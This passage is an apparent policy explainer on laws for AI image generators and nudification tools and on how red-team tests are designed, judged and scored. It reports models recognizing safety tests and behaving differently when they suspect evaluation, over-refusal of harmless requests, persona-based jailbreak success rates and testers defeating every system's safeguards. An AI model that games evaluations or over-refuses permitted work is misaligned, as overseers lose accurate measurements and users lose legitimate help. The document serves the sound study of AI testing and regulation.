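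The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would go much further on testing. It would require developers of advanced systems to take part in an evaluation programme at the Department of Energy before release or face fines of at least $1 million a day. However, the bill concentrates on catastrophic risks, so it might not lead to any testing for fake nudes. Any bill that the current Congress has not passed lapses when the next one convenes in January 2027.

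### California, New York and Texas

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. When they release a model, they must also publish summaries of those assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

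The law requires disclosure but does not prescribe a test. However, a large developer that promises certain tests in its framework breaks the law if it skips them, so the amount of testing the law can enforce depends on how much the developer promises. The definition of catastrophic risk also excludes most of the harms covered here, since it requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

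Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, after agreeing amendments modelled on California's law. The Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. It will require large developers to publish their safety protocols and report serious incidents within 72 hours, where California normally allows 15 days. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

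Texas encourages testing but does not require it. Its Responsible AI Governance Act, also in force since 1 January 2026, prohibits systems developed with intent to create CSAM or explicit deepfakes of minors, according to the law firm Baker Botts. A developer has a defence if it discovers a violation through its own testing, including red-teaming, or substantially complies with a recognized risk framework such as that of the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology. The attorney general must also give the company 60 days to correct a violation before suing. Penalties run up to $200,000 for a violation the company cannot correct.

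This removes one reason not to test, the fear that prosecutors will use a written record of failures as evidence. But the incentive is weak for companies that make ordinary generators, because the prohibition depends on intent. A company that never meant to produce abuse material faces little liability whether or not it tests.

### Minnesota's nudification law

Minnesota became the first American state to ban nudification technology outright, according to MultiState's *Minnesota Bans Nudification Technology in First-of-Its-Kind Law*. Texas and California had already passed laws aimed at operators of nudification services. The Minnesota law passed by 197 votes to one and took effect on 1 August 2026.

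The Minnesota Legislature's *Chapter 72--H.F.No. 1606* prohibits anyone who owns or controls a website, program or other service from letting a user "nudify" an image or video, or doing it for the user. Nudifying means altering or generating an image or video to show an intimate part of an identifiable person that the original did not show, realistically enough that a reasonable person would believe the part belongs to the person depicted. The law also forbids advertising such a service. It exempts tools that require substantial technical or artistic skill from the user, which protects traditional photo editors.

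The attorney general can seek up to $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use. A victim can sue separately for up to three times the actual damages, plus punitive damages and legal costs.

This is the purest outcome duty among these laws, because good safeguards are no defence. If users made 10,000 attempts to nudify people and a provider blocked 99.5% of them, the other 50 would expose it to as much as $25 million in civil penalties. Unlike in Britain or the EU, its safeguards could affect only the size of the penalty.

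Minnesota's law also has no exception for consent or testing. The volunteers in the photo-editor example agreed to let testers try to undress their pictures, but a successful attempt might still breach the law if the hired tester counts as a "user", which the law does not define.

### xAI's challenge

xAI, whose Grok Imagine tool makes and edits pictures, sued Minnesota's attorney general, Keith Ellison, on 27 July 2026. It argued that the law violates the First Amendment, which protects free speech, by banning images according to their content and by reaching far more images than the state has reason to ban.

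Minnesota's law takes its definition of "intimate part" from the state's criminal code, which includes the inner thigh, the buttocks and the breast. xAI said the ban therefore covers pictures without nudity, such as a satirical image that turns a male politician into a shirtless strongman. It objected that the law has no exceptions for political, journalistic, artistic or medical images, or for adults who consent. It also objected that the law requires no proof of knowledge or intent, and so could hold a provider liable even if it forbids nudification and enforces the rule. It said existing laws against sharing such images would restrict less speech.

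In its *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI’s Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026), the Minnesota Attorney General's Office mainly argued that the law regulates what a tool can do, and that a tool is not speech. Courts apply intermediate scrutiny to a law that restricts speech only incidentally. This test is more lenient than strict scrutiny, which usually applies to bans based on content and would require the state to show that it had chosen the least restrictive effective means.

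Ellison's office also argued that xAI had no right to sue on its users' behalf because its interests conflict with theirs. The company says it prohibits nudification, and it has sued users for evading its filters. Because xAI challenged the whole law before anyone had enforced it, it had to show that the law's unconstitutional applications substantially outweigh its legitimate ones. The state considered that hopeless for a law that covers so much CSAM, and cited xAI's own 2026 figures of 50,000 suspended accounts, more than 70,000 reports to NCMEC and 244 arrests.

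On consent, the state replied that an adult who wants a nude photograph can take one. It said laws against sharing come too late because the injury occurs when the tool makes the image, and many victims never learn who made it. It added that xAI could disable the offending feature without shutting down the rest of Grok Imagine.

The state's answer on breadth is less convincing. It argued that the realism requirement exempts parody entirely, but it also suggested making the image of the shirtless politician in Photoshop, which would be unnecessary if the exemption covered that image. A lifelike picture can be satirical because of its caption or setting. The state also accepted that the law covers editing a picture of a fully clothed person to show them in a Speedo, arguing that people should choose how much of their body to show. That is a serious privacy argument, but it confirms that the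 ban extends beyond nudity. The EU's ban generally does not cover such swimwear edits.

Techdirt's *Judge To xAI* criticises xAI's delay but also faults Minnesota's legislature for ignoring a "clear roadmap" from the state's supreme court for a law that would survive strict scrutiny. In 2020, the court upheld the state's law against sharing real intimate images, partly because the law required intent and a lack of consent and contained exceptions. A nudification law with a consent exception and a defence for adequate safeguards would be easier to defend in court, and would still cover services built to create nude images of strangers.

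So far the court rulings have mostly been about timing. On 31 July, District Judge Donovan Frank refused xAI a temporary restraining order. xAI had asked for it nearly three months after the governor signed the law and three days before it took effect, and Frank (2026), in *Order*, took the delay as a sign "that harm is not immediate". On 4 September he also refused a preliminary injunction, which would have suspended enforcement during the lawsuit. He found that the balance of harms and the public interest tipped "steeply" towards the state, the office reported in *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026). He did not discuss whether xAI was likely to win its First Amendment claim, according to AI Challenge Watch's case tracker, *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*.

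Constantin (2026), in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*, reported in August that the US Justice Department had filed in support of xAI.

xAI appealed, and on 2 October the federal appeals court for the 8th Circuit put the law on hold while the appeal proceeds, as reported in MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). The order was one sentence long and gave no reasons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026). Courts normally consider the challenger's chance of winning before granting such an order, so it is a mildly encouraging sign for xAI, but it doesn't settle whether the law is constitutional.

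The law had an effect even in its two months of operation. Ticong (2026), in *Minnesota's AI 'Nudification' Law Already Changed Grok*, reported that xAI changed Grok in the state after the ban began. This is evidence that an outcome duty with a large penalty can change a provider's behaviour before anyone enforces it. It does not show whether Minnesotans then made fewer fake nudes or used another tool.

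### The rules compared

| Rule | Who must comply | Main requirement | In force | Maximum penalty | Type of duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK generator offence | Makers and suppliers of tools for fake intimate images | Do not make or supply them; defence for all reasonable steps | 29 June 2026 | 3 years in prison | Outcome, with a defence |
| UK Online Safety Act | Social networks, search engines; other AI services if ministers extend it | Assess and reduce the risk of illegal content | In stages; illegal-content duties since March 2025 | £18 million or 10% of revenue, whichever is higher | Mostly process |
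| Australian standard | High-impact generative AI services; model-sharing sites | Generators: test and repair. Sites: enforce terms of use | 22 December 2024 | A$49.5 million | Mostly process |
| US executive order | Developers of the most powerful models | Report red-team results | October 2023 to January 2025 | None specified in the order | Process (reporting) |
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers, with more duties for large ones | Publish risk frameworks and assessments | 1 January 2026 | $1 million per violation | Process (disclosure) |
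| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Publish protocols; report incidents | Due 1 January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million | Process (disclosure) |
| Texas AI act | Developers and distributors | Do not build systems intended for CSAM; defence for testing | 1 January 2026 | $200,000 per uncorrectable violation | Ban based on intent |
| Minnesota nudification law | Owners and controllers of services | Do not let users nudify identifiable people | 1 August 2026; on hold since 2 October | $500,000 per access, download or use | Outcome |

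## How red-team tests are run and scored

Australia requires some providers to test their models, and British and European law favour providers who can prove that their safeguards work. None of these laws sets out a test procedure, so the people who run a test decide which harms to look for, what to tell the testers, how hard to attack, who judges the outputs and how to count the failures. Two research teams found, in papers from November 2026, that some of these decisions can change the result nearly as much as testing a different model would.

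### Choosing the harms and instructing the testers

A test starts with a list of harms and a choice of target. A company can test the model alone or the finished product with its filters. A good result for the product doesn't apply to the model inside it, which another company may license without the filters. The list matters as much as the target, because testers who spend two weeks on bioweapons will probably not discover that the product can alter photos to make people appear nude.

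The testers then need instructions. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 published exercises and methods, 38 with human attackers and 190 automated, and found that instructions vary along thirteen dimensions. Four concern the text: how specific the risk is, how long the instructions are, whether they give examples and whether they define harm. The other nine concern the exercise: the testers' expertise, the part of the system they attack, what they may not do, their role, the method of evaluation, the format of their reports, their time or query budget, whether they work at the same time, and how the organizers reward them. One exercise told people little more than to "make the AI behave badly", while others gave several hundred words of rules. Time limits ranged from thirty minutes to two weeks.

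The team tested whether the wording of red-team instructions matters when the rest of the exercise stays the same. They used five real instruction sheets from Anthropic, Meta, the Korean university KAIST, the security company Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body. A language model rewrote each sheet for three kinds of harm (physical, psychological, and harm to a person's autonomy) at three levels of detail, producing 45 versions. The least detailed version might ask for "physical harm" in general, and the most detailed might ask for instructions for making one named poison. An attacking model wrote 100 prompts for each version and refined them with a standard method, and the team sent them to five open-weight models. Of the 22,500 attacks, 20,812 produced a response that a judging model could score.

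Sheets with worked examples led to a higher attack success rate (21.7%) than sheets without them (14.4%). Sheets that defined harm led to a lower rate (15.1%) than those that didn't (18.7%). Short and long instructions led to higher rates (18.0% and 19.2%) than medium-length ones (14.9%). The effect of detail depended on the harm and the target model. On GLM-5.2, which is relatively well guarded, attacks aimed at physical harm in general succeeded 13.9% of the time, but those aimed at one specific physical harm succeeded only 5.3% of the time. A provider could therefore get a reassuring figure by asking testers to focus on the harm its model guards against best.

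The findings on examples and definitions are weaker than the size of the experiment suggests. The team deliberately varied only the kind of harm and the level of detail. Examples and definitions came with the original sheets, so those comparisons rely on five documents that also differ in other ways, and thousands of extra attacks can't separate the causes. The attackers were programs, and people might respond differently to the same sheet. The finding on the kind of harm is more reliable. Switching from one kind of harm to another changed the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24 on average, compared with about 1.31 for switching the target model. The main patterns held when the team used a frontier model as the attacker and when they used it as the target.

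Feffer and colleagues conclude that readers need to know the instructions behind a success rate to interpret it. If publishing the exact instructions would help attackers, they suggest describing them along the thirteen dimensions instead. A regulator that reads "no failures for sexual content" would then at least learn whether testers had asked for fake nudes of real people.

### Attacking by hand or by program

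Human testers can follow a hunch, notice a kind of failure nobody listed and recognize when an answer would be useful to a criminal. They are also slow, and the work exposes them to disturbing material. Automated programs can send thousands of prompts overnight and repeat the same attack after every change to the model. Most begin with seed prompts and have a language model vary them, so the results depend partly on the seeds and the instructions for varying them.

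*Persona Teaming* (Deng, Kim and colleagues, 2025) measured how the success rate of an automated attack on GPT-4o changed when the attack prompts were written in character. The rate was 11% without a character, 13% with a yoga instructor or a stay-at-home mother, 18% with a political strategist and 28% with a historical revisionist. Each condition produced about 2,000 prompts. GPT-4o wrote the attacks, answered them and judged the answers, so the absolute rates may not hold for other systems. The differences are still large, given that the target and the attack program stayed the same.

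Rules differ on which kind of attacker a test should imitate. The EU's nudification ban covers what people can obtain without significant technical modification, so tests of most products should imitate an ordinary customer who rephrases a request a few times. The EU's Code of Practice calls for testing that matches the effort of a realistic attacker, who for a weapons risk might be a determined specialist. The same product could have an attack success rate near zero in the first kind of test and a much higher one in the second.

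### Judging the outputs

A judge, either a person or a program, decides which outputs count as harmful. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers on text models in full. Only five developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none. Most of the rest borrowed a definition from earlier work or left the definition to the judging program.

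They then tested how much the judge matters. The team attacked two older open-weight models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, with 520 harmful requests and had eight automated judges score the same 1,040 responses. The first author labelled all the responses by hand, using written criteria, and found 48 harmful ones, or 4.6%. The judges' rates for the individual models ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. Four of the judges show how the errors arise, with both models combined:

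| Judge | Harmful responses caught (of 48) | Harmless responses flagged (of 992) | Reported success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 48 | 0 | 4.6% |
| List of refusal phrases | 41 | 27 | 6.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 45 | 20 | 6.3% |
| HarmBench classifier | 27 | 6 | 3.2% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 13 | 45 | 5.6% |

OpenAI Moderation missed 35 of the 48 harmful responses, but its overall rate was within a percentage point of the human rate because its false alarms roughly offset the misses. Checking only whether the overall rate looked plausible would not have revealed these errors. The tool classified each response without the request, and flagged many refusals that mentioned bombs or weapons. It also had no category for misinformation, which accounted for 23 of the misses.

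The choice of judge can also reverse which model looks safer. The human labels showed little difference between the two models (4.2% and 5.0%). The HarmBench classifier put Llama-2's rate at more than twice Llama-3's, while OpenAI Moderation put Llama-3's at more than twice Llama-2's. The result also depends on the cut-off used with a given judge. One judge scored responses from 1 to 5, and the success rate was 4.6% if a score of 3 counted as harmful but 1.3% if only a 5 did.

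Some of these disagreements reflect different definitions of harm rather than mistakes. When asked for fake news, Llama-3 wrote an obviously absurd story about pirates. Llama Guard 3 and OpenAI Moderation flagged it for violence, while the HarmBench classifier and one other judge treated it as parody. The human labels come from one person, so they are a reference point rather than the truth. All eight judges scored a second attack, which altered the models themselves, as far more successful than the first. The choice of judge matters most when success rates are low or close together, as they will be for most products whose makers are trying to comply with a law.

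### What a judge cannot see in a picture

An image judge also can't tell from a nude picture whether the person in it consented, which can determine whether the picture is lawful. Testers therefore have to settle the question of consent before the test begins. As in the photo-editor example, they can use adult volunteers who have consented to the test to stand in for people who haven't consented. They then offer no proof of consent and count every nude result as a failure.

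This works for a product that should never generate nude images of real people, but not for a service that lawfully makes explicit pictures of consenting adults, where a nude result may be correct. Testers of such a service have to attack its consent check instead, for example by submitting requests with no consent record or with another person's, and count how many go through.

Identity is also hard to judge. If an image-editing tool returns a nude body with a stranger's face, the picture may no longer depict an identifiable person. A face-matching program can compare the result with the uploaded photograph, but somebody has to decide how close a match must be, and classmates may recognize a girl by her bedroom or necklace even if the face has changed. When the test uses a text prompt instead of a photograph, the generator may reproduce a celebrity's face from its training data, so the judge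 needs reference photographs. If the prompt names an unknown private person, the result will probably resemble nobody in particular.

Even when scorers judge only what a picture shows, the result depends on which law they apply. Minnesota's definition of an intimate part includes the inner thigh, while the EU's ban generally excludes images of people in swimwear. The same thousand test pictures could therefore have quite different failure rates under the two laws.

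Image generators usually start from random noise, so a prompt that produces a harmless picture once may produce a harmful one on the next try. Testers need several pictures for each prompt, and must say whether their results count harmful pictures or requests that produced at least one. If a service returns four pictures per request and each has an independent 1% chance of being harmful, about 3.9% of requests will produce at least one harmful picture.

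### From outputs to a rate

Of the 76 papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed, 66 reported an attack success rate. Because this rate describes a single attempt, it can make a product sound safer than it is against someone who keeps trying. At a 3% success rate, the chance of at least one success in 20 independent attempts is about 46% (1 − 0.97²⁰).

Repeated attempts may not be independent. Suppose p is 3% because three prompts in every hundred always work and the others never do. Someone who picks one prompt at random and sends it 20 times still has only a 3% chance of success, while someone who picks 20 different prompts from a large pool has about a 46% chance. A person who learns from each refusal may do even better. Two products with the same p can therefore differ greatly in how well they withstand repeated attempts, and a test can distinguish them only if it records retries of the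 same prompt separately from new prompts.

A test with no failures doesn't show that p is zero. If p were 1% or higher, the chance of no failures in 300 independent attempts would be at most 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. After 300 attempts without a failure, testers can therefore say with 95% confidence that p is no higher than about 1%. This upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of attempts, so showing that p is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 attempts without a failure.

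The same reasoning applies when a test finds a few failures. OpenAI's test of its newest image generator apparently included 193 sexual prompts and one failure, a rate of 0.52%. The 95% upper limit on the true rate is about 2.4%, more than four times the observed rate. These limits also apply only to prompts like those in the test, so 300 attempts in English without a failure provide very little evidence about requests in Polish.

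### Correcting for the judge's errors

A judge's errors matter more as harmful outputs become rarer. Suppose 1% of 10,000 outputs are harmful, and a judge catches 90% of harmful outputs and correctly clears 95% of harmless ones. The judge flags 90 of the 100 harmful outputs and 495 of the 9,900 harmless ones. The reported rate is therefore 5.85%, nearly six times the true rate.

Anyone who knows the judge's two accuracy rates can undo this:

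true rate = (reported rate + share of harmless outputs cleared − 1) ÷ (share of harmful outputs caught + share of harmless outputs cleared − 1)

With the numbers above, that is (0.0585 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.95 − 1), or 0.0085 ÷ 0.85, which is 1%.

The correction is sensitive to small errors in the judge's estimated accuracy. If the judge clears 95% of harmless outputs but the testers believe it clears 96%, the formula gives 2.2%. If they believe it clears 94%, the result is slightly below zero, which is impossible. To estimate a rate near 1% precisely, they would have to measure the judge's accuracy on thousands of hand-labelled harmless outputs that resemble those in the test. Some judges are also much less accurate than this one. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, found that their automated jailbreak judge flagged 61% to 70% of responses to plain, harmless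 prompts, and they declined to report attack success rates.

Reading every flagged output by hand is often the better remedy. In the example, people would read 585 outputs and discard the 495 false alarms. They would still miss the ten harmful outputs among the 9,415 that the judge had cleared, and a random check of 300 cleared outputs would probably find none of them. To measure how often the judge misses harmful outputs, testers can add outputs they already know are harmful and count how many the judge flags.

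### Benchmarks and over-refusal

A benchmark tests different models with the same prompts, judge and scoring. MLCommons, an industry consortium, released the first full version of its AILuminate benchmark for text systems in December 2024. It covers twelve kinds of hazard, including child sexual exploitation, hate and help with weapons. MLCommons keeps half of the benchmark's 24,000 prompts secret so that developers can't train a model on them. Several language models judge the answers, and the system receives one of five grades. Most grades depend on how the system's rate of unacceptable answers compares with that of a set of reference models, but the highest requires a rate below 0.1%. If the judges wrongly flagged one harmless answer in a thousand, even a system that gave only harmless answers would miss the highest grade.

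Since AILuminate's grade depends only on the share of unacceptable answers, and a refusal normally counts as acceptable, a system that refused everything could earn the highest grade. Other benchmarks test for over-refusal. XSTest has 250 safe prompts that resemble dangerous ones, such as how to "kill" a computer process, and 200 unsafe prompts for contrast. OR-Bench is a similar test with about 80,000 prompts. JailbreakBench matches each of 100 harmful requests with a harmless one on a related topic, which makes it harder for a model to do well by avoiding whole subjects.

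Zhang and colleagues used these matched requests to show that a score based only on harmful prompts can be very misleading. When the requests were written plainly, the open-weight model Llama-3.1-8B refused 92% of the harmful ones and 10% of the harmless ones. When the same requests were in an unusual format, it refused 99% of both. In that format, another model, Qwen2.5-7B, refused 91% of the harmful requests and 30% of the harmless ones. A benchmark with only harmful prompts would rank Llama above Qwen, even though Llama refused harmless requests as often as harmful ones.

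The proposed "harm gap" is the refusal rate for harmful requests minus the refusal rate for harmless ones. In the unusual format, it was zero for Llama and 61 percentage points for Qwen. The gap is useful for flagging problems, but it is a poor pass mark by itself, because a model that refuses 61% of harmful requests and no harmless ones would have the same gap as Qwen and be much more dangerous. A regulator would need to see both rates. For an image editor, the matched harmless requests might include retouching a beach photograph, restoring a classical nude or drawing a medical diagram.

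### Models that suspect a test

A test predicts how a model will behave in real use only if the model behaves similarly in both. Language models that reason in writing before they answer now often mention that they may be in a test. In one of AISI's pre-release tests, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered this possibility in 96% of runs, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote that an evaluator was reading its reasoning. These results come from *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a December 2026 study of how well people can still oversee AI systems. In other tests, AISI found that every model it examined could reliably tell AISI's test scenarios from real use when asked to.

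*Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reported in June that, within a few months, Chinese models had gone from almost never recognizing a test to doing so nearly as often as American models.

Recognizing a test changes a model's safety score only if it changes the model's answers. In *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, Zhuang and Aranguri (2026) gave the open-weight model Qwen3-32B 55 harmful prompts, 500 times each. The model refused 34.7% of the time when its reasoning did not mention a test, 42.6% when its reasoning said the user was testing its abilities, and 79.8% when its reasoning said the user was testing its safety. Its overall refusal rate was 44.7%. If suspicion of a test caused the whole difference, a model that suspected nothing would have complied 65.3% of the time, ten percentage points more than the 55.3% measured.

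That is probably an upper estimate for these prompts, because the most blatantly dangerous ones may cause both suspicion and refusal. The pair also chose the 55 prompts because they tend to arouse suspicion, so the effect on an ordinary set could be smaller. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites other studies that also link voiced suspicion to more refusals and inflated safety scores. It also cites experiments in which researchers changed a model's compliance by manipulating its internal signals that it was being tested.

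A model can also look worse when it suspects it is being tested. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* describes models that comply more readily with harmful requests when there seem to be no real consequences. At OpenAI, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared six models in safety tests and in similar real tasks in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*. The models worked as agents and had to respond properly to warnings and restrictions. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured changed its success rate considerably. Giving it the correct objective and giving it a wrong one moved the rate in opposite directions.

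Regulators can't adjust every test score by the same amount to account for a model's awareness of being tested. They need a measurement of that effect for each product, and providers don't always supply one. Anthropic's safety assessment of Mythos 5.2 reports that awareness of a test shaped a choice in 43% of audit transcripts. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company gives little or no estimate of how the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction.

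Most of this evidence comes from elaborate scenarios for agents or from prompts in a recognizable jailbreak style. A one-line request to undress a person in a photograph looks much the same from a tester or a customer, so a model's ability to recognize tests should distort these results less. Testers can reduce the distortion further by copying the wording, length and typing errors of real requests. A provider can also compare test results with a reviewed sample of actual use, as OpenAI has started to do for its agents.

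### What a legal pass mark would have to specify

China already attaches numbers to some of its tests, while the EU requires "adequate" safeguards without giving a figure. Suppose a legislature wanted to set a limit of 1%. Before two laboratories could agree on whether a product met it, the law or a technical standard would have to settle several other matters:

- **The forbidden output.** For pictures, this means listing the body parts that count, how realistic the result must be, and how to represent missing consent and test for identity.
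- **The product.** Testers should attack the version that customers receive, with its filters on, and repeat the test after major changes.
- **The attacker.** The rules would have to fix the instructions, skill, languages and number of attempts. Some of the prompts should stay secret and change regularly.
- **The judge.** Providers would report how often their judge misses harmful outputs and flags harmless ones, on a sample that people have labelled.
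- **The unit.** One per cent of pictures, of requests and of persistent users are very different limits.
- **Over-refusal.** Without a second limit for harmless requests, a provider could pass by blocking nearly everything.
- **Real use.** Somebody has to check that the test result resembles what happens after release.

The limit also needs a rule that accounts for chance. If the law required 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, a provider could meet it with 300 attempts and no failures. But a product with a true rate of 0.5%, half the limit, would have only a 22% chance of passing. With 3,000 attempts, the regulator could allow 20 failures at the same level of confidence, and that product would pass about nine times in ten. Small samples therefore penalize good products under a confidence requirement. If the regulator looks only at the measured rate, small samples let some bad products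 through. The EU's Code of Practice handles uncertainty more loosely. It calls for signatories to include a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable (Apollo Research, 2026).

A regulator could instead measure how long skilled attackers need to defeat a product. AISI's testers took minutes to find a general way around the safeguards on one generation of models and several hours for a later generation, roughly a 40-fold increase, according to *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a British government announcement. They still got past the safeguards of every system they tested. Hours of expert effort are easier to understand than a percentage, and testers can't dilute the result by adding easy prompts. But the figure depends heavily on which experts the regulator hires, and other attackers may need only a few minutes once one of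 those experts publishes a method.

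## Testing for images that are illegal to make

Testers can't measure an attack success rate for CSAM in the usual way, because they would have to prompt a generator for CSAM and count how often it produced some. Making such an image is a crime in most countries, and British law has no general exception for researchers or for pictures of children who don't exist.

Testers face the greatest legal danger when they find a serious fault, because if the generator complies with even one request, they have made CSAM. Running the test overnight with nobody watching spares staff from seeing the image, but making or possessing it is still an offence. Testers can break the law even if they create a criminal image inadvertently, according to *AI imagery getting more ‘extreme’ as IWF welcomes new rules* (2025), from the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove abuse material from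 the internet.

The UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) concluded that developers could not identify when their safeguards failed or check that a fix had worked. Yet Australia requires some providers to test for this risk, and the EU expects providers to show that their safeguards work under its ban.

### The European Union

The EU's ban on CSAM systems could have made testing even harder, because it also forbids professional users from using a system to generate CSAM, which is what red-teamers do. However, Recital 13 of the *Digital Omnibus on AI* states that the ban should not prevent the use of a system where a "without right" defence applies under national law. The phrase comes from a 2011 directive, which requires member states to punish CSAM offences committed "without right" and so leaves room for people who have a lawful reason. The recital's examples are authorities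 who generate material to investigate crime and red-teamers who assess whether a system complies with the ban.

This clarifies the position under the AI Act, but not under criminal law. Recital 15 also states that the ban does not preclude prosecution under other laws, so a red-teamer in a country whose criminal code has no suitable defence could comply with the AI Act and still face charges. Even if EU legislators now regard red-teaming as a lawful reason everywhere, a recital can't create a defence that national law lacks, and few company lawyers would want to be the first to rely on that reading in court. The example also covers only tests of compliance with the ban, so an academic studying how image models learn to combine ideas has a weaker claim to it.

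### Britain's authorised testers

In November 2025 the British government announced that ministers would be able to designate testers. The UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* gave AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation as examples. The bill then before Parliament already contained a narrower power to authorise tests of CSAM generators. Hanson (2025) explained in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* that the new power would also cover extreme pornography, non-consensual intimate images and advice on grooming children.

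The final version is in sections 111 and 112 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, in force since 29 June 2026. Ministers first make regulations, which both Houses of Parliament must approve. The Secretary of State can then authorise particular testers. They gain a defence to a list of offences while they investigate whether someone built a tool to make prohibited material, or test whether people could use it to do so. The offences include making and possessing indecent images of children, creating or requesting fake intimate images of adults, and possessing advice on how to abuse children. The last of these matters for testing chatbots, because a tester who obtains such advice from one may then possess an illegal document.

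Sections 111 and 112 therefore protect nobody until ministers have made the regulations and authorised a tester. A May 2026 government factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* still described the defence as a power available to the Secretary of State and named no authorised organisation. It is unclear whether ministers have used the power since.

The Act's new offence for CSAM generators, which had not come into force by July, has a separate defence for acts done to prevent, detect or investigate crime. A developer without authorisation might rely on this defence, but would have to prove it after being charged, whereas authorisation would settle the matter before the test starts.

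The scheme permits testing but does not require it, so a developer that does not want to know how its model behaves can choose not to apply. The NSPCC, a children's charity, wants testing to be compulsory, according to Digital Watch's *UK moves to curb AI-generated child abuse imagery with pre-release testing*. AISI's *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material* describes a protocol, written with Thorn, for how developers and model-hosting sites should act on test results, but adopting it is also voluntary.

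### The United States

American federal law doesn't protect companies or researchers who create CSAM in a test. Mithani (2025) reports in *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* that some states, such as Arkansas, exempt adversarial testing from their own possession laws. Texas has a defence for developers who discover violations through red-teaming. Neither state exemptions nor the Texas defence can stop a federal prosecution.

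Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford University, is the best-known advocate of changing this. In a New York Times essay quoted in Pixel Envy's *Adequate Red Teaming of A.I. Models Requires Better Policy*, she wrote that current laws do not "correctly distinguish" well-meaning testers from malicious users, and that this frightens companies away from rigorous testing. She wants Congress to pass a narrow safe harbour that would protect good-faith testers from prosecution and lawsuits.

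Other routes are quicker, but Pfefferkorn considers them weaker. The Justice Department could publish a letter promising not to prosecute red-teamers, similar to its 2022 policy against charging good-faith security researchers under the federal hacking law. The president could also issue an executive order. But a later administration could withdraw either one, as Trump did with Biden's order on AI. The department could also make private agreements with companies, but it would have to negotiate each one separately.

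Pfefferkorn says the main political obstacle is a feeling in Congress that a safe harbour would help big technology companies when lawmakers ought to punish them. She thinks supporters could overcome it by following the example of the REPORT Act of 2024, a short law that made companies keep their CSAM reports for a year. It passed the Senate by unanimous consent and the House by voice vote. In January 2026, after the Grok scandal, she urged Congress to hold immediate hearings on what a safe harbour should cover, according to Stanford HAI's *Riana Pfefferkorn*.

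The legal uncertainty slows even specialists. David Rust-Smith, an engineer at Thorn, told Mithani that when a Thorn model performs badly, his team has to wait for feedback from partners who may lawfully store and review CSAM. Thorn would do more red-teaming itself if it knew which parts were legally risky. Anthropic said its in-house experts red-team for child sexual exploitation material, but did not say how. Few companies discuss the subject publicly, so outsiders can't tell how close their tests come to actual CSAM.

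### What developers test instead

Most companies have had to rely on what AISI calls "indirect and imperfect methods". One is to test separately whether a model can draw naked adults and whether it can draw children in ordinary scenes, both of which are lawful to test. Thorn treats a model that can do both as capable of combining them.

A positive result is a useful warning, but it can't show how often the finished product, with its filters on, would produce an abusive image. Almost any general image generator can draw children, so in practice the test mostly shows whether the model can draw naked adults. A model that can't is more reassuring, but the testers may have missed a prompt that works, and if the model is open-weight, somebody can retrain it to restore the missing ability.

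Early results from an international team suggest that it is hard to remove one of the two abilities by filtering the training data. Elissa Redmiles of Georgetown University told Mithani that the team had automatically filtered out about 94% of the training data for a concept such as images of children, and the model could still draw a child wearing glasses. If a data set contained a million pictures of children, removing 94% would leave 60,000. Testing a harmless combination let the researchers look at the results lawfully, but it also limits what they can conclude, because a model may combine children with glasses more easily than with sexual content.

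Developers can also run hash matching on the training data. A match proves that the data contained CSAM, which the developer can then remove and report. Finding no match proves much less, because hash matching misses new images and a model can still combine lawful images into an unlawful one. The check also requires access to the training data, which a site that hosts other people's models may not have. Kale, Portnoff and colleagues write in *Child Safety Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety* (2026) that current techniques for recovering training images from a finished model would involve prompting it for CSAM, which violates American law.

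Developers can also test the filters without generating images. They can send written requests to the prompt filter and count how many it blocks. To test an output filter, they can ask an organisation that may lawfully hold CSAM to run the filter on real material and return only the scores.

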